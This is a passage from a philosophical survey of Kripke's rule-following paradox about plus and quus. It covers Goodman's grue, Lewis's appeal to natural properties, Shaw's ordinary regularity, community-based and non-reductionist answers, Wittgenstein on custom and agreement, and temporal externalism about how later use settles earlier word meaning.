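We can see that something is green without knowing the date, but this doesn't break the tie. We can imagine a creature that uses a single word, without consulting a calendar, for the green things it meets before t and the blue things it meets afterwards. We would say that its way of sorting changed at t, and it would say the same of ours. This shows that we and the creature have different inductive biases, but not which of us is sorting correctly.

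Goodman's own answer was that when two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict about new cases, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicate. A predicate becomes entrenched as people project it, which means concluding from examined cases that it will also hold of unexamined ones. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" hardly ever, so "green" is much better entrenched.

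Entrenchment is a reasonable description of which predictions people accept, but it can't settle what a word means, because it relies on past use again. Goodman assigns entrenchment to a predicate's extension, so words true of exactly the same things are equally entrenched. To find out which extension is well entrenched, we need to know which one "green" had in past use. If speakers meant grue by "green", then the extension of "grue" is the well entrenched one. Kripke adapts Goodman's question of why we shouldn't predict that emeralds will go on being grue, and asks how we know that "green" didn't mean grue all along. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* contrasts this debt to Goodman with Kripke's claim that Wittgenstein's problem was wholly new.

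### Kripke's reply to simplicity

Perhaps plus is the better hypothesis because it is simpler. Scientists prefer simple hypotheses all the time, and Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, gives a small example. Suppose that measurements of two quantities come out as follows:

| X | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 2 | 6 | 8 | 18 |

Almost anyone would guess that Y is twice X. Adding brackets like those that produced a rival to squaring gives a rival rule here too, but nobody would expect it to be right. The two rules give different values when X is 5, so measuring Y there can show which is right. Until someone does, it is sensible to prefer the simpler rule.

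Kripke objects that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is already a fact for them to be about. Physicists with rival hypotheses about electrons rely on experiments and simplicity because they can't see electrons directly. A being who could see them would need neither. But according to the sceptic, even a being who knew everything about the speaker would find nothing that made him mean plus. If so, there is no hidden fact for "he meant plus" and "he meant quus" to describe, and the simplicity of one of them can't create one. This objection does not depend on simplicity being relative or hard to define, although Kripke grants that a Martian might find quus simpler than plus. Mathematicians can measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, but the result partly depends on the programming language.

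Simplicity is an answer to underdetermination, where the evidence fits several rules but only one is correct. If a teacher seals a formula in an envelope and asks the class to guess it, the class can reasonably bet on a simple one, because there is a formula to guess. The sceptic claims that no fact settles which rule a speaker meant, so there is no correct answer for simplicity to help find.

Kripke's objection is decisive if simplicity is only evidence about what someone means. It doesn't rule out the bolder view that something like simplicity helps make it true that they mean plus.

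### Lewis on natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis defended a view of this kind in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). If every class of things, however miscellaneous, counts as a property, then any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. A teapot would be as much like a thunderstorm as like another teapot. Lewis says that to make sense of real resemblance, we need to recognise an elite minority of natural properties, which make the things that share them alike and matter to what those things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would count as much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

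Lewis uses this distinction to answer Hilary Putnam, who had argued that any consistent theory comes out true under countless interpretations of its words, provided the world contains enough things. Saying what our words refer to doesn't exclude the unwanted interpretations, because it only adds more sentences to the theory, and these also have countless interpretations. Lewis accepts the reasoning but concludes that something other than our statements must limit what we refer to. "It takes two to make a reference", he writes, and philosophers had looked only at the person referring. Some things are more eligible to be referred to than others. Lewis's cat Bruce is highly eligible, because density and chemical composition change abruptly where he ends. The cat-shaped chunk of matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce is less eligible, because it has no such boundary.

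The argument that bears on plus and quus is about thought. We start with a person's inner states, described only by their causes and effects, and try to assign them contents that fit those causes and effects. A state that typically makes her hand go up may be an intention to raise her hand, and one typically caused by round things in front of her eyes may be an experience of something round.

Lewis then shows that fit leaves far too many possibilities open. If two possible worlds are alike in everything the person ever observes or does, we can exchange the probabilities and values she gives them, and her behaviour will make just as much sense as before. We could therefore interpret an ordinary, kindly person as wanting everything outside her experience to be horrible.

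To rule this out, Lewis adds principles of charity, under which we should ascribe to a person attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived her life. We should interpret her as expecting things to be green rather than grue. We should also interpret her as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life if she was not born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if she was. Naturalness matters here because Lewis holds that the reasonable attitudes are the ones whose contents are not severely unnatural.

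Lewis applies this to Kripke's puzzle. Everything the speaker has done fits both adding and quadding. Neither is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it means giving the sum in some cases or 5 in the others. Lewis concludes that the speaker intends to add. The speaker needn't have anything in his head that favours plus, as long as he has nothing that favours quus. Someone could still intend to quadd, but it would take a special effort, such as deciding tomorrow to quadd from then on to tease philosophers.

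Goodman's symmetry shows how much this argument depends on naturalness. In a language whose basic words are "quus" and "qum", plus is the disjunctive function. Counting disjunctions can favour plus only if one vocabulary is better than the other, and Lewis holds that the better vocabulary is the one closer to the natural properties. Some philosophers, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes, deny that there is any such difference in the world and think we project human concerns and purposes onto it when we call properties natural. If they are right, Lewis's answer describes only our own inductive bias.

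If Lewis is right, however, Kripke's reply to simplicity does not apply to his view. Lewis holds that having a certain content consists in being assigned it by the best interpretation, and that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation best. Naturalness therefore helps determine that the speaker means plus, rather than serving as evidence for it. This claim also differs from the prediction that minds will tend to settle on natural categories, which is closer to what some AI researchers call the natural abstraction hypothesis. On Lewis's view, naturalness would favour plus even if we had no evidence about how people's minds usually work.

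### Objections to Lewis

Properties such as charge are natural because of their role in resemblance and causation. Numbers have no causal powers, so, as Boghossian argues, it isn't clear what would make one function on numbers more natural than another. We could define "natural" as whatever favours plus over quus, but he compares this to explaining what knowledge adds to justified true belief by naming the missing ingredient "q". We could instead start from the notion that explains similarity or laws of nature and show that it also favours plus, but Boghossian sees no obvious notion that covers both properties and functions.

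A defender of Lewis can reply that he compares the activities of adding and quadding, and that activities can resemble one another. This helps with ordinary sums, where a person who quadds has to check the size of the numbers and do something different when they are large. It helps less when the two functions differ only for numbers too large for anyone to grasp, because nobody ever performs the part of quadding that makes it different. Lewis can appeal to merely possible calculators, since on his account properties have possible as well as actual instances. But then we have to judge which possible calculations are alike, which is hard to do without first deciding that plus is the more uniform function.

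Boghossian also has an argument that makes something like naturalness seem necessary. Suppose quus differs from plus only for inaccessible numbers, and everyone whose dispositions fit both functions means plus. Then a person who meant quus by an undefined symbol would need different dispositions. But human dispositions can differ only over accessible numbers, where quus agrees with plus, so she would have to break the rule for quus in order to mean it. Since that is absurd, no human being could mean quus by an undefined symbol. Boghossian finds this result peculiar and asks what makes plus so special. Lewis can accept the result and answer the question, because he thinks meaning quus takes some positive step, such as defining it.

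J. R. G. Williams raised a different problem in 2007. He reads Lewis as holding that our words mean what the best theory of our use says they mean, where the best theory fits the data and is simple when spelled out in terms of fundamental physical properties. But logicians can interpret any consistent theory so that all its words are about numbers. "Horse" would be true of certain numbers, and every sentence we accept would still come out true. Simplicity may not rule out this interpretation, because defining "horse" in terms of mass and charge would take an enormously long definition, and a longer one still in a world with more complicated physics. Williams argues that there could be worlds much like ours in which the arithmetical interpretation was the simpler one, so that, on this view, people there would be talking about numbers whenever they seemed to be talking about horses.

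Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, replies that Williams wrongly treats the arithmetical interpretation as independent of the fundamental properties. Brian Weatherson goes further in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, arguing that the slogan "meaning is use plus naturalness" is only a rule of thumb and that Williams's challenge doesn't apply to Lewis's actual theory. Lewis's 1983 paper gives Weatherson some support. In it, Lewis wants to interpret thought before language, and he requires that an experience typically caused by round things be an experience of something round. It is hard to see how an interpretation on which people think only about numbers could meet that requirement. Williams's objection is therefore stronger against the slogan than against Lewis's theory, but most people who say that naturalness solves Kripke's problem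 have the slogan in mind.

Even if Lewis has found the right extension for "+", he may not have explained why the speaker should answer "125". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carla Merino-Rajme argued in 2015 that his proposal fails on this point. A schoolchild doing a sum has never heard of natural properties, so the fact that plus is more natural than quus can't be her reason for writing 125. Lewis fails the normativity condition if it requires the speaker to be able to point to the fact that justifies her answer, but he can meet it if it requires only that 125 is the true answer, given what she means, and that she wants to give the true answer.

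### Shaw's ordinary regularity

James Shaw, in *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023), tries to keep what is right in Lewis's answer without the metaphysics. He begins with a speaker's answers in good circumstances, from 1 + 1 = 2 up to 56 + 56 = 112. The speaker could continue with 57 + 56 = 113, 57 + 57 = 114 and so on, or could answer "5" every time. Shaw says that addition is plainly the more regular and uniform continuation, in the everyday sense of those words. On his view, the speaker means addition because of the answers already given and the fact that addition is their most regular continuation. Since that continuation covers numbers of any size, the speaker's limited lifespan and brain don't matter.

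Shaw objects to Lewis that nobody considers metaphysical naturalness when deciding what someone means. Suppose physicists discovered that some bent colour word could be defined more briefly than "green" in terms of the most fundamental properties. We would not conclude that people had been misusing "green" all their lives. But everyday regularity does matter to us. Wittgenstein imagines people whose sounds are too irregular for us to call them a language.

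Oskari Kuusela objects, in the symposium, that Shaw has forgotten the pupil who wrote 1004. If what counts as the same depends on the rule, we can't use sameness to determine which rule someone is following. Shaw can reply that the pupil is wrong about which continuation is more regular, just as he might be wrong about which of two lines is straighter. But Shaw relies on our ordinary notion of regularity, and people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have a different one. He needs to explain why our notion, rather than theirs, should determine what they mean. Lewis doesn't face this question, because he thinks the world makes plus special.

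Alexander Miller suspects that Shaw's answer also begs the question, as Kripke thought the appeal to simplicity did, but this is less clear in Shaw's case. Like Lewis, Shaw says that regularity helps make it true that someone means plus, so he isn't using it as evidence for a fact that the sceptic denies. The sceptic can ask why regularity should have this role, but he needs a better reason to doubt it than that someone could define an alternative.

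### Knowing what one means

If naturalness or regularity helps to determine what I mean, it is unclear how I know what I mean. I don't examine my past answers, compare the functions that fit them and conclude that I must have meant the most natural one. Kripke and Crispin Wright both made this point against simplicity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia extends it to Lewis's appeal to naturalness. It adds that people are normally authorities on what they mean but not on the structure of the world. If that structure helps to determine what they mean, it is puzzling that we take their word for what they mean.

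Miller uses the objection against Shaw in the form of a dilemma. If judgements about regularity are also immediate and yet depend on cases we have never considered, then the same puzzle arises for them. If they aren't like this, it is unclear why they are relevant to meaning.

Shaw replies that a speaker need not consult the facts that give her word its meaning. He imagines a child who has learnt the word "even" and is now learning the word "meaning". She calls 66 even, but when asked whether 66 counts as "even" as she means the word, she says no. We would conclude that she hasn't yet understood "meaning". To master that word, she has to be disposed to say that her word "even" covers 66 whenever she is disposed to call 66 even, but she doesn't need to consult either disposition. Similarly, a Spanish speaker means water by "agua" partly because of a causal connection between her use of the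 word and water. The same connection makes her belief about what "agua" means a belief about water, so she can be right without investigating where the word came from.

This is a good answer to the claim that we would have to infer what we mean, and Lewis could use it too, but it does not show that outside facts play such a large part. Chalmers, in *Twentieth Excursus*, is interested in the idea that natural properties attract reference, but sees little reason to accept versions on which the world fixes content largely independently of our minds. Lewis's version is more moderate, since the speaker's own states must fit the content, and she can override the presumption in favour of plus by deciding to quadd.

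Ginsborg thinks Lewis and Shaw are both answering the wrong demand. On her view, "125" is the right way to go on from the speaker's earlier answers, whatever he meant by them, and he can know this without knowing what he meant. She calls this primitive normativity. Shaw replies with a case in which we do look to the past. If you learned that a brain injury had made you confuse "+" with "×", even in memory, and that all your earlier answers to "+" questions were products, you would naturally conclude that you used to mean multiplication and that 3,876 is the answer that fits your old meaning. But Ginsborg could accept this, because a product is also the right way to continue a series of products.

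Ginsborg and Shaw's underlying disagreement is about whether an answer is correct because it is the same as what came before. Ginsborg argues the reverse. She holds that children must grasp how a pattern ought to continue, or which toys belong together, before they can have the concept of sameness. She may be right about children, but this would not refute Shaw. People recognised water long before they had the concept of a molecule, yet water consists of molecules. Similarly, regularity could be part of what makes an answer correct even if children learn to recognise correct answers before they have the concept of sameness.

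## Whether a community or a practice picks out one rule

Appeals to a speaker's dispositions, or to the naturalness of the functions she might mean, leave out other people, but nobody learns to add alone. Parents and teachers correct a child's sums, and customers complain when they get the wrong change. Kripke thought that other people were key to living with the sceptic's argument, although he did not think they supplied the missing fact about what a speaker means.

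### The sceptical solution

Kripke distinguishes two ways to answer the sceptic. To give a straight solution, one must find the fact that makes someone mean plus. To give a sceptical solution, one grants that there is no such fact but holds that our ordinary talk of meaning never needed one. Hume gave a sceptical solution for causation. Wright (1984) explains in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* that, for Hume, when we talk of causes we project an attitude of our own onto the regularities we observe, rather than report a further fact behind them.

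The philosopher George Wilson distinguishes two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The basic sceptical conclusion is that no fact about a speaker makes him mean plus. The radical sceptical conclusion is that nobody ever means anything by any word. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion but rejects the radical one, which Kripke calls "insane and intolerable".

To hold this position, Kripke has to give up the assumption that a sentence gets its meaning from its truth condition, which is what has to be the case for it to be true. "The cat is on the mat" seems to work this way. If "Jones means plus by '+'" did too, it would need a fact about Jones to make it true, and the sceptic has argued that there isn't one. So Kripke asks instead in what circumstances we may assert the sentence (its assertibility conditions), and what use it is to us to assert it then.

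Jones is entitled to say that he means plus, and to answer "125" to 68 + 57, just because he feels confident and is inclined to. The rest of us may say that he means plus if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially for simple sums. He can make mistakes, as long as they look like slips in following our procedure. But if he keeps giving bizarre answers, such as "5" for 68 + 57, we stop saying that he means plus. This practice of saying what people mean is useful because we rely on one another's words. Kripke borrows Wittgenstein's example of a customer who gives a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five, handing over an apple with each one. We need to know which grocers will do this and which will do something quus-like. Kripke takes it as a brute fact that most of us count and add alike.

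Comparison with other speakers lets Kripke distinguish seeming right from being right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since birth. If Crusoe feels confident that "green" applies to a blue object, nobody can say he is wrong, so whatever seems right to him is right. If he lived among other speakers, they could disagree with him even when he felt confident.

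However, the sceptical solution does not identify anything about Jones that rules out quus. Our rejection of quus means only that we would stop counting him as someone who adds if he answered "5". Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, says that on Kripke's account "rule-follower" becomes an honorific for people who conform to the community's habits.

### Whether a whole community could mean quus

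Paul Horwich defends a straight solution that appeals to the community. On his community-use theory, a person means by a word whatever it means in her community, and the community's dispositions determine what that is. Kripke himself does not say that 125 is correct because the community would give that answer, since this would make the community's dispositions the very fact that the sceptic denies. Horwich's theory deals well with the woman who never carries, because the people around her do carry. It does not help with numbers too large for anyone to take in, since, as Blackburn noted, a community's dispositions are finite too.

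Blackburn also argues that the community faces the problem that was supposed to be special to Crusoe. If everyone is inclined to give the same answer, nobody is left to say that it is wrong, and whatever seems right to the community is right. Blackburn suggests that Crusoe might be able to tell seeming right from being right by interacting with his past self through the signs he used earlier. For example, he might find that yesterday's tally of his goats does not match the goats in the pen, and conclude that he had miscounted.

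Boghossian questions whether the assertibility conditions need to mention a community at all. Suppose we may say that Jones means plus if he has answered most addition questions so far with the sum. This condition mentions only Jones. The sceptic might object that "sum" could itself have a quus-like meaning, but Kripke dismisses the same objection to his own account, because any description of our practice has to be in our language. Boghossian argues that this condition is also more basic than Kripke's. If I had good reason to think that drink or senility was spoiling my arithmetic, it would be absurd to insist that Jones agree with me. I should ask only that he agree with the answers I give when I add reliably, which makes the mention of my answers redundant. This is a convincing account of what we do, since we treat agreement as a sign that someone is adding and stop relying on it when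 we have reason to think that our own sums are wrong.

### The incoherence objection

Boghossian, Anandi Hattiangadi and Alexander Miller all argue that we can't give up facts about meaning and still have a working practice of talking about meaning. Their argument is clearest against an error theory, which holds that every statement of the form "this sentence means such-and-such" is false. If the theory is true, no sentence means anything. But a sentence must mean something to be false, so those statements could not be false, which contradicts the theory.

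An error theorist might say that statements such as "Jones means plus" are false but useful. The philosopher J. L. Mackie said this about moral judgements, which he thought helped people cooperate. We could then keep saying "Jones means plus" whenever Jones's answers agree with ours. But that policy is itself a rule, and the error theorist denies that anything accords with a rule or breaks it.

Most commentators think Kripke's Wittgenstein holds a different view, non-factualism, on which "Jones means plus" is not used to state a fact and so is not false. Many other sentences aren't used to state facts either, but there are still right and wrong occasions for using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Let's write a fugue!" Suppose Glenn uses this sentence correctly if he plans to write a fugue. A quus-like alternative is that he uses it correctly if it is before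 a certain date and he plans to write a fugue, or if it is that date or later and he plans to write a novel. If Glenn's sentence has a definite meaning, something must rule out the alternative.

The same is true of "Jones means plus". Kripke gives conditions under which we may assert this sentence, but our past use of it also fits quus-like assertibility conditions. If no fact rules these out, the conditions for saying that Jones means plus are no more settled than what Jones means. Wright concluded that to accept the sceptical argument is to "uncage a tiger", having made this same point soon after Kripke's book appeared.

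*Semantic Non-factualism in Kripke's Wittgenstein* (Boyd 2017) gives the fullest reply. It distinguishes the claim that Joe associates a certain assertibility condition with "plus" from the claim that English speakers are warranted in using "plus" in certain conditions. The claim about Joe resembles "Joe means plus", so Kripke can treat it as non-factual too. Only the claim about the language needs to state a fact. But the sceptic can ask about this fact as well. If English speakers are warranted in writing "125" after "68 + 57 =", something must make that so, and all their past use also fits other conditions. Boyd shows that Kripke can avoid contradicting himself about Joe, but doesn't show how the conditions for the whole language become definite.

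Boyd has a better answer to a second argument, which is about truth. Boghossian claims that a non-factualist needs truth to be a real property, since otherwise it is hard to say what a meaningful statement such as "Jones means plus" lacks. But if there is no fact about what a sentence means, there is no fact about whether it is true, so truth is not a real property. Boyd replies that "truth condition" has two senses. In the sense taken from Wittgenstein's early view, a statement's truth condition is a possible fact that corresponds to it and would make it true. Kripke's Wittgenstein denies that any statement has a truth condition in this sense. He can still accept the deflationary sense, in which "Jones means plus" is true if and only if Jones means plus, and there is nothing more to truth than that. He can then say that some sentences state facts and others don't, without explaining the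 difference in terms of truth. This reply removes the contradiction but not the quus-like assertibility conditions.

Allan Gibbard defends an account of meaning modelled on expressivism in ethics, which explains moral claims by the states of mind they express. On the version his critics discuss, claims about meaning express plans. Hattiangadi objects that expressivists about ethics can assume that states of mind have content, but expressivists about meaning can't, because they are trying to explain content.

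Gibbard replied in 2018 by comparing meaning with goodness. Suppose that being good consists in being pleasurable, which is a natural property. The claim that goodness consists in this property is still an ethical claim, and an expressivist such as A. J. Ayer would say that making it amounts to cheering for whatever is pleasurable. Similarly, meaning plus could consist in some natural property, even if the claim that it does expresses a plan. This may save Gibbard from incoherence, but only if some natural property distinguishes people who mean plus from people who mean quus. The obvious candidate is a disposition, so he still has to solve the finitude problem.

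### Meaning that time settles

Wilson thinks that Kripke's Wittgenstein never gave up facts about meaning, only a theory of them called classical realism. On this theory, speakers give a word its meaning by first picking out a property, such as being a horse, and making it the standard for using the word. Wilson's argument, as Boyd sets it out, has three premises:

- If a property is the standard for a speaker's word, some fact about the speaker makes it the standard.
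- There are no such facts.
- People do mean things by their words.

It follows that words can have meaning even if no standard is set in advance. The argument is valid, and it makes the sceptic's reasoning an objection to a particular theory of meaning rather than to meaning itself.

Wilson holds instead that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time", as speakers apply their ordinary criteria for saying what someone means. People rule out quus when they meet 68 + 57, accept "125" and treat "5" as a sign that someone doesn't mean plus. But it is not clear what ruled it out before then. In this respect Wilson comes close to meaning finitism, the view that no application of a word is correct or incorrect until speakers have dealt with it.

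Michael Kremer has objected that Wilson's view may turn into a form of subjectivism. Miller argues that the sceptic can raise the same problem about our criteria for saying that Jones means plus. If those criteria make it a fact that he does, we need to know why they are our criteria, rather than quus-like ones that fit everything we have said so far. Boyd replies that Miller can't use this argument while also reading Kripke as a coherent non-factualist, since that reading needs definite assertibility conditions too. That is a fair criticism of Miller's interpretation of Kripke, but it doesn't help Wilson, because a good argument against assertibility conditions would count against both readings.

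### Declining to reduce meaning

Non-reductionists hold that there are facts about meaning, but that we can't explain them without mentioning meaning or understanding. Kripke considered the proposal that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state and called it desperate. He could not see how a state of a finite mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

Boghossian thinks that Kripke needed an argument that something is wrong with such states, and that he didn't give one. Wright points out that we are already familiar with states of this kind. Suppose I intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses on my land. My intention covers any number of future trespassers, none of whom I have thought about individually. Familiar examples like this make it harder to call general intentions mysterious. The sceptic can still ask what makes my intention one about trespassers rather than about some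 deviant alternative. A non-reductionist has to answer either that nothing further does, or that the question is confused.

John McDowell thinks that the paradox rests on a confused assumption, that a person must interpret whatever she has in mind before it can guide what she does. That assumption starts the regress of interpretations, which we could stop only by imagining a final one that nobody could interpret in another way. McDowell reads Wittgenstein as rejecting the assumption. Someone who has grown up with signposts sees one and turns left without first choosing between ways of taking it. Similarly, someone trained in the custom of adding simply understands "+" as plus. Quus is ruled out because her understanding is already an understanding of addition.

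The strongest objection to McDowell is that the sceptic does not need to assume that understanding is always interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that the extensionality condition alone raises the question of what makes some uses correct and others incorrect. The finitude problem, for example, does not depend on how a speaker interprets anything. McDowell shows that understanding does not have to be interpretation, but this leaves open what makes a speaker's understanding an understanding of plus.

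Miller argues in *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning* (2024) that to mean plus by "+" is to intend your use of the sign to meet a certain standard. He takes it as a primitive fact that this standard is addition rather than quaddition. He also gives human nature a part, because people are so alike that training in addition almost always succeeds.

Much of Miller's book is about whether such an intention could guide anyone. Among other arguments, Miller criticizes one made in 2012 by Boghossian, who later reviewed the book (Boghossian 2025). Boghossian argued that to follow a rule, you have to accept it and then infer what it requires in the present case. But inferring is itself a way of following a rule, so you would have to follow another rule first, and so on without end.

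Wright raised a related problem about the simplest words. A chess player can follow the rule for castling because she can see where the pieces are without knowing that rule. To follow a rule for calling red things "red", you would first have to judge that something is red, so you would need the concept before you could use the word. Wright concluded that in such basic cases we are not really guided by anything.

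Miller replies that a trained speaker applies the rule directly, without first making an inference or a judgement. This reply blocks both arguments, and Miller identifies which fact rules out quus. But he can say little about why the training produced an intention to add, and he doesn't explain how a finite creature comes to have an intention that covers every sum. Kripke's complaint about primitive states is therefore the strongest objection to Miller too.

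In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* (2011), Ginsborg agrees with dispositionalists that someone who means plus is disposed to answer "125", but adds that the speaker must also take this answer to be appropriate, given her earlier answers. A parrot could have the disposition without this attitude. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity. Because the attitude does not depend on knowing a rule, she hopes to use it to explain meaning without presupposing meaning. Her account rules out quus because "5" would not seem appropriate to the speaker.

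Ginsborg's account works for 68 + 57, but speakers can have attitudes only toward answers they can consider. When the numbers are too large to take in, neither the sum nor "5" strikes a speaker as appropriate, so attitudes don't cover these cases any more than dispositions do. Miller's *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* argues that Ginsborg must choose between full-blown non-reductionism and reductive dispositionalism. If the attitude already has addition as its content, she has assumed what she set out to explain. If it doesn't, she needs dispositions to settle which function the speaker means.

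Verheggen accepts that we can't reduce meaning to anything else, but thinks we can still say what it requires. She develops Donald Davidson's idea of triangulation, in which two individuals respond to each other and to the same things in the world. On her view, a person's words have standards of correctness only if they are aware that they might be mistaken, and they can gain that awareness only by using language with someone else. If I say there are six eggs in a box and you say seven, we can both look again. We don't have to use words in the same way as each other or as a wider community. Verheggen therefore calls her position interpersonalist and contrasts it with communitarian views.

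Blackburn's Crusoe is a problem for Verheggen because Crusoe seems to discover a mistake alone, by comparing his tally with his goats. She could reply that he must already take the marks to mean something. But even if another speaker is necessary, two people who meant quus could correct each other's sums as easily as two people who meant plus. Verheggen can say that their commitments rule out one function or the other. She does not claim to explain those commitments without mentioning meaning, so her argument gives a condition for meaning anything at all but does not show how speakers come to mean plus in particular.

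### Training, custom and agreement

In section 198 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what a signpost has to do with the way a person walks. He suggests that the person has been trained to react to it in a particular way, but adds that training is not enough, because a person goes by a signpost only if there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. In section 199, he says that following a rule could not be something that only one person did, only once in his life. He concludes in section 202 that following a rule is a practice, and that thinking you are following a rule is different from following it.

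Kripke, McDowell and Christopher Peacocke take Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule to be about communities. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker reply that a practice needs many occasions rather than many people, so Robinson Crusoe could have one if he did something regularly. Section 199 of the *Philosophical Investigations* does not settle the matter, since it rules out a rule that one person follows only once but leaves open whether someone could follow a rule alone every day.

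In a 1939 lecture, Wittgenstein gives other people a clearer role. As quoted by Child (2024) in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, he points to a coat and tells his students that tailors now call its colour "Boo". He says that the students would all go on in the same way, for instance by fetching a coat of that colour, although the word might have ten thousand meanings. But he denies that this would be the right way. He says that to know the meaning of "boo" is to use it "in the same way as other people do". This is plausible for a newly introduced word, because the tailors could have used "boo" for a style of coat, and the students' single example would not have made that a mistake.

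In sections 217 to 219, Wittgenstein returns to the point where I have no more reasons to give for following the rule as I do, and can only say that this is what I do. He treats the idea that the rule has already laid out every step, like rails that run to infinity, as a picture of what it is like to follow a rule. I follow the rule blindly, in the sense that I don't choose between possible next steps. But the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 also follows it blindly in this sense, so following blindly can't be what makes one of us right and the other wrong.

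In section 241 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, someone asks whether human agreement decides what is true or false. Wittgenstein answers that truth and falsity belong to what people say, while their agreement is in the language they use. He calls this agreement in form of life, not in opinions. In section 242, he adds that people who communicate must agree in their judgements as well as their definitions. He compares this with measurement, where describing a method is different from stating a result, but we would not call something measuring unless the results were fairly constant.

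The comparison with measuring suggests that agreement makes rule-following possible, but does not make particular answers correct. If measurements of the same table never matched, there could be no practice of measuring, and "two metres long" would have no use. It does not follow that agreement makes a table two metres long. Likewise, if people's answers to sums varied at random, there would be no such thing as adding, but agreement does not make 125 the sum of 68 and 57. Child makes a similar point about chess, which has its rules because people play by them, but once they do, the rules determine whether a move is legal.

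This reading also allows for mistakes that everyone makes. If every clerk in a country copied the same misprinted table of sums, they would all agree and all be wrong. Someone who thinks agreement makes answers correct would have to say the clerks were right until somebody objected.

However, if agreement is only a background condition, it can't single out plus. Experiments can measure how closely people agree only on the cases they have been given, and their agreement on those cases fits plus and countless other functions. McDowell and Miller would reply that people's agreement is agreement in adding, and that we should not try to describe it in more basic terms. Anyone who wants a further explanation has to combine agreement with something else, such as the naturalness of plus, or argue that what speakers do later helps settle what they meant before.

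## What the history of words shows about later use settling earlier meaning

Temporal externalism is the view that how people use a word later helps to settle what it meant earlier. It would widen the search for a fact that makes plus what a speaker meant, since most of Kripke's candidates lie in the speaker's past or present. Its defenders start from cases in which speakers seem to take the view for granted, strange as it sounds.

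### Words that could have gone either way

The best-known case is a 1982 thought experiment by the philosopher Mark Wilson about the Druids, a people on a remote island where every bird can fly and nothing else does. In Reinikainen's retelling (*Meaning in time*, 2022), an aeroplane passes overhead and the Druids call it a great silver bird. If they had instead first found it months after it crashed in a far corner of the island, they would have called it a great silver house and learned only later that some houses fly.

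Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards But Understand Backwards*, turned this into an argument about meaning. In his version, an islander called Edwin uses the word "ave" for the local birds. Edwin believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things, and both beliefs are true of everything he has met. If he first sees planes in the air, he calls them aves, and when one lands he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first sees planes on the ground, he says they are not aves, and when one takes off he concludes that aves are not the only things that fly. In both cases he thinks he has discovered that one of his beliefs was false, and it does not occur to him that "ave" has changed its meaning. He thinks he always meant "flying thing" by it in the first case and "bird" in the second.

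Jackman's other main case, also adapted from Wilson, is closer to real life. Around 1820, as he tells it, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a type of zebra native to Kenya. A few years later they found a zebra with different markings in what is now Zimbabwe and called it Chapman's zebra. They later discovered that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi river, where one gradually shades into the other, and classed them as two races of a single species. If they had explored the Zambezi before reaching Zimbabwe, they would probably have said that Grant's zebra ranges over most of East Africa and looks different further south. The name would then have covered the whole species. Jackman's story is a simplified model of how a name can develop, since zoologists in fact named Chapman's zebra in the 1860s and Grant's in the 1890s.

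The history of gold is a better-documented example. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, points out that before modern chemistry, platinum passed the usual tests for gold, such as being malleable and dissolving in aqua regia, a mixture of strong acids. In the eighteenth century, chemists found tests that separate the two metals. Very little of what people then called gold was platinum, so the chemists treated platinum as something that people had mistaken for gold. When prospectors found large deposits of platinum in South Africa in the 1920s, chemists already distinguished the two metals. If that platinum had come into circulation before the new tests, the gold supply might have contained enough of it for chemists to announce that there were two kinds of gold.

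Later use seems to have settled the meaning of "jade", a word that covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Hilary Putnam discussed the example in 1975 and supposed that the Chinese had not recognised a difference between them. Joseph LaPorte later argued that they had. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite began to arrive from Burma in the eighteenth century, and they could tell that it was a different stone. People came to count it as jade anyway. If LaPorte is right, they were deciding how to use the word, and they knew enough to have decided otherwise.

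Isaac Newton's word "mass" combined discovery with decision. Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and also that its mass stays the same however fast it moves. According to the theory of relativity, no single quantity fits both beliefs. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but grows with speed, while proper mass stays the same but does not give the right momentum. The two are related as follows, where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light:

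relativistic mass = proper mass ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

At three fifths of the speed of light, an object's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its proper mass, but at the speed of a cannonball the difference is far too small for Newton to have noticed. In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki recount Hartry Field's 1973 conclusion that nothing determines which of the two quantities Newton was referring to, so his word "mass" partially referred to each. After physicists discovered that Newton's beliefs about mass conflicted, they had to choose which quantity should keep the name. They have used "mass" for both, though most now reserve it for proper mass.

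These cases are good evidence that earlier use can leave a question open until speakers later settle it, and that accidents, such as the order in which people meet things, can affect their answer. They are much weaker evidence that the later answer was correct all along. Edwin is sure that he always meant "flying thing", but if the first plane had been on the ground, he would have been just as sure that he always meant "bird". His confidence shows how natural the step felt to him, just as writing 1004 felt natural to Wittgenstein's pupil.

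### Equilibria and histories

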